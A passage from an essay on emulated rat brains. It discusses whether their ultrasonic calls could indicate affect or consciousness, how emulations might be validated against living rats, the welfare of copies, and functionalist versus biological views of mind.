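| Give copies a mildly unpleasant event, then the same choice | Copies that make more long 22-kHz calls do not avoid the material more |
| Reduce dopamine's effects without impairing movement | FM calls fall but the preference for tickling does not |

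A bad result would be ambiguous, because the emulation might be inaccurate. Researchers would first have to show that it matched living rats in other ways. Exceptions to the textbook rule would be especially useful for this. If an emulated rat made the calls associated with positive affect for every reward, including a first dose of morphine, it would fit the rule better than a real rat does, which would suggest that somebody had built the rule in.

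Minnick and colleagues' procedure would be a good model for these checks. They wrote down their criteria for success before testing 15 pathways with known functions, and compared each with a shuffled network. Seven passed fully, and some of the others failed for identifiable reasons. For example, one escape signal did not reach its muscle because the wiring map omits a kind of electrical connection. An equally small omission might prevent a rat emulation from producing calls.

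Even perfect results from copies of one rat would apply only to that rat. Tests with shocks or other painful stimuli would also raise the question Sandberg started from, because each copy would be another animal that might suffer. Restoring the saved state afterwards would erase the memory of the pain but would not undo any pain that had occurred.

### What calls add when every neuron is visible

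Listening to an emulated rat's calls might seem pointless, because an observer could look at any neuron at any moment, and a call carries far less information than the brain activity behind it.

Seeing a neuron fire doesn't show what its activity means for the animal. Minnick and colleagues call the balance between two groups of the fly's output neurons "valence", and they can do so because earlier behavioural experiments showed that one group drives approach and the other avoidance. Without such evidence, an observer might take any rise in a rat's dopamine as a sign of pleasure, although dopamine also rises during some unpleasant events.

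Calls also allow a comparison with living rats, since an ultrasonic microphone can record them, though nobody can record every neuron in a living rat's brain. If the emulated rat and its living counterpart call in the same situations, that is some evidence that the whole chain from forebrain to larynx works.

Calls would be most informative if researchers could also observe the brain's activity. If an emulated rat was silent, they could check whether the forebrain was driving the vocal system while something else suppressed the call. They could also repeat Shimoju's thalamus experiment in an emulation and trace whether the signal behind each call passed through the reward system, which might help explain why the rats kept calling.

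### Whether the emulation feels anything

A faithful call could show that an emulated rat is in a state that functions like a living rat's pleasure, for example by making the rat return to whatever caused it. Paul and Mendl would call that state affect. But if the emulation feels nothing, the call could not indicate that it feels good.

An emulated rat brain's calls cannot by themselves show whether it is conscious, because its program determines them and an accurate emulation makes the same calls either way. Suppose that 89% of calls of a certain kind would accompany pleasure if the emulation were conscious, and that an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that it is. The chance that a given call of that kind accompanies felt pleasure is then 0.89 × 0.20, or about 18%. Hearing more calls would raise the 20% only if they showed that the emulation was accurate and if accuracy were enough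 for consciousness.

Functionalists think an emulated rat brain's motor output could be read as a measure of affect, just as a rat's calls are. They hold that a state is pleasure because of its causes and effects, including its effects on other mental states, and not because of the material that carries it. In the 1990s, the philosopher David Chalmers gave a well-known argument for a similar conclusion. He imagined replacing a person's neurons one at a time with chips that do exactly the same job. The person would behave normally throughout and keep insisting that nothing had changed. If consciousness depended on living tissue, it would have to either fade without the person noticing or vanish when a single neuron was replaced. Chalmers found both implausible.

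This argument supports attributing consciousness only to an emulation that copies the right functions, and nobody knows how much detail that requires. Zanichelli and colleagues list the roles of neuromodulators, glial cells and particular proteins as open questions. A functionalist could therefore deny that a rat emulation without dopamine feels pleasure, even if it produces trill calls.

On biological views of consciousness, an emulation could be complete in every detail and feel nothing. John Searle argued in 1980 that a computer simulation of a storm leaves nobody wet, and that a simulated brain likewise need not have a mind. The neuroscientist Anil Seth suggests that consciousness may depend on being alive, because he thinks feelings are rooted in how a body regulates itself to survive. Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory instead ties consciousness to the physical causal structure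 of the hardware, so the same rat program might be conscious on one machine and not on another. If any of these views is right, an emulation on an ordinary computer feels nothing when it produces a trill.

Functionalists reply that a simulation can share some properties of what it simulates. A simulated calculator really does add, even though a simulated storm isn't wet. The dispute is then over whether feeling is more like addition or wetness, and experiments on rats can't answer that. Zanichelli and colleagues leave consciousness out of their report, and Schons writes that we do not yet understand how the firing of neurons relates to it.

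Under Sandberg's principle of analogy, researchers could decide how to treat an emulated rat without first settling whether its calls reflect affect. If an accurate emulation produced a long alarm call, they would have a reason to stop what they were doing to it, as they would with a living rat. The same call from a network trained on recordings would carry much less weight, because only the sound would be like a rat's.
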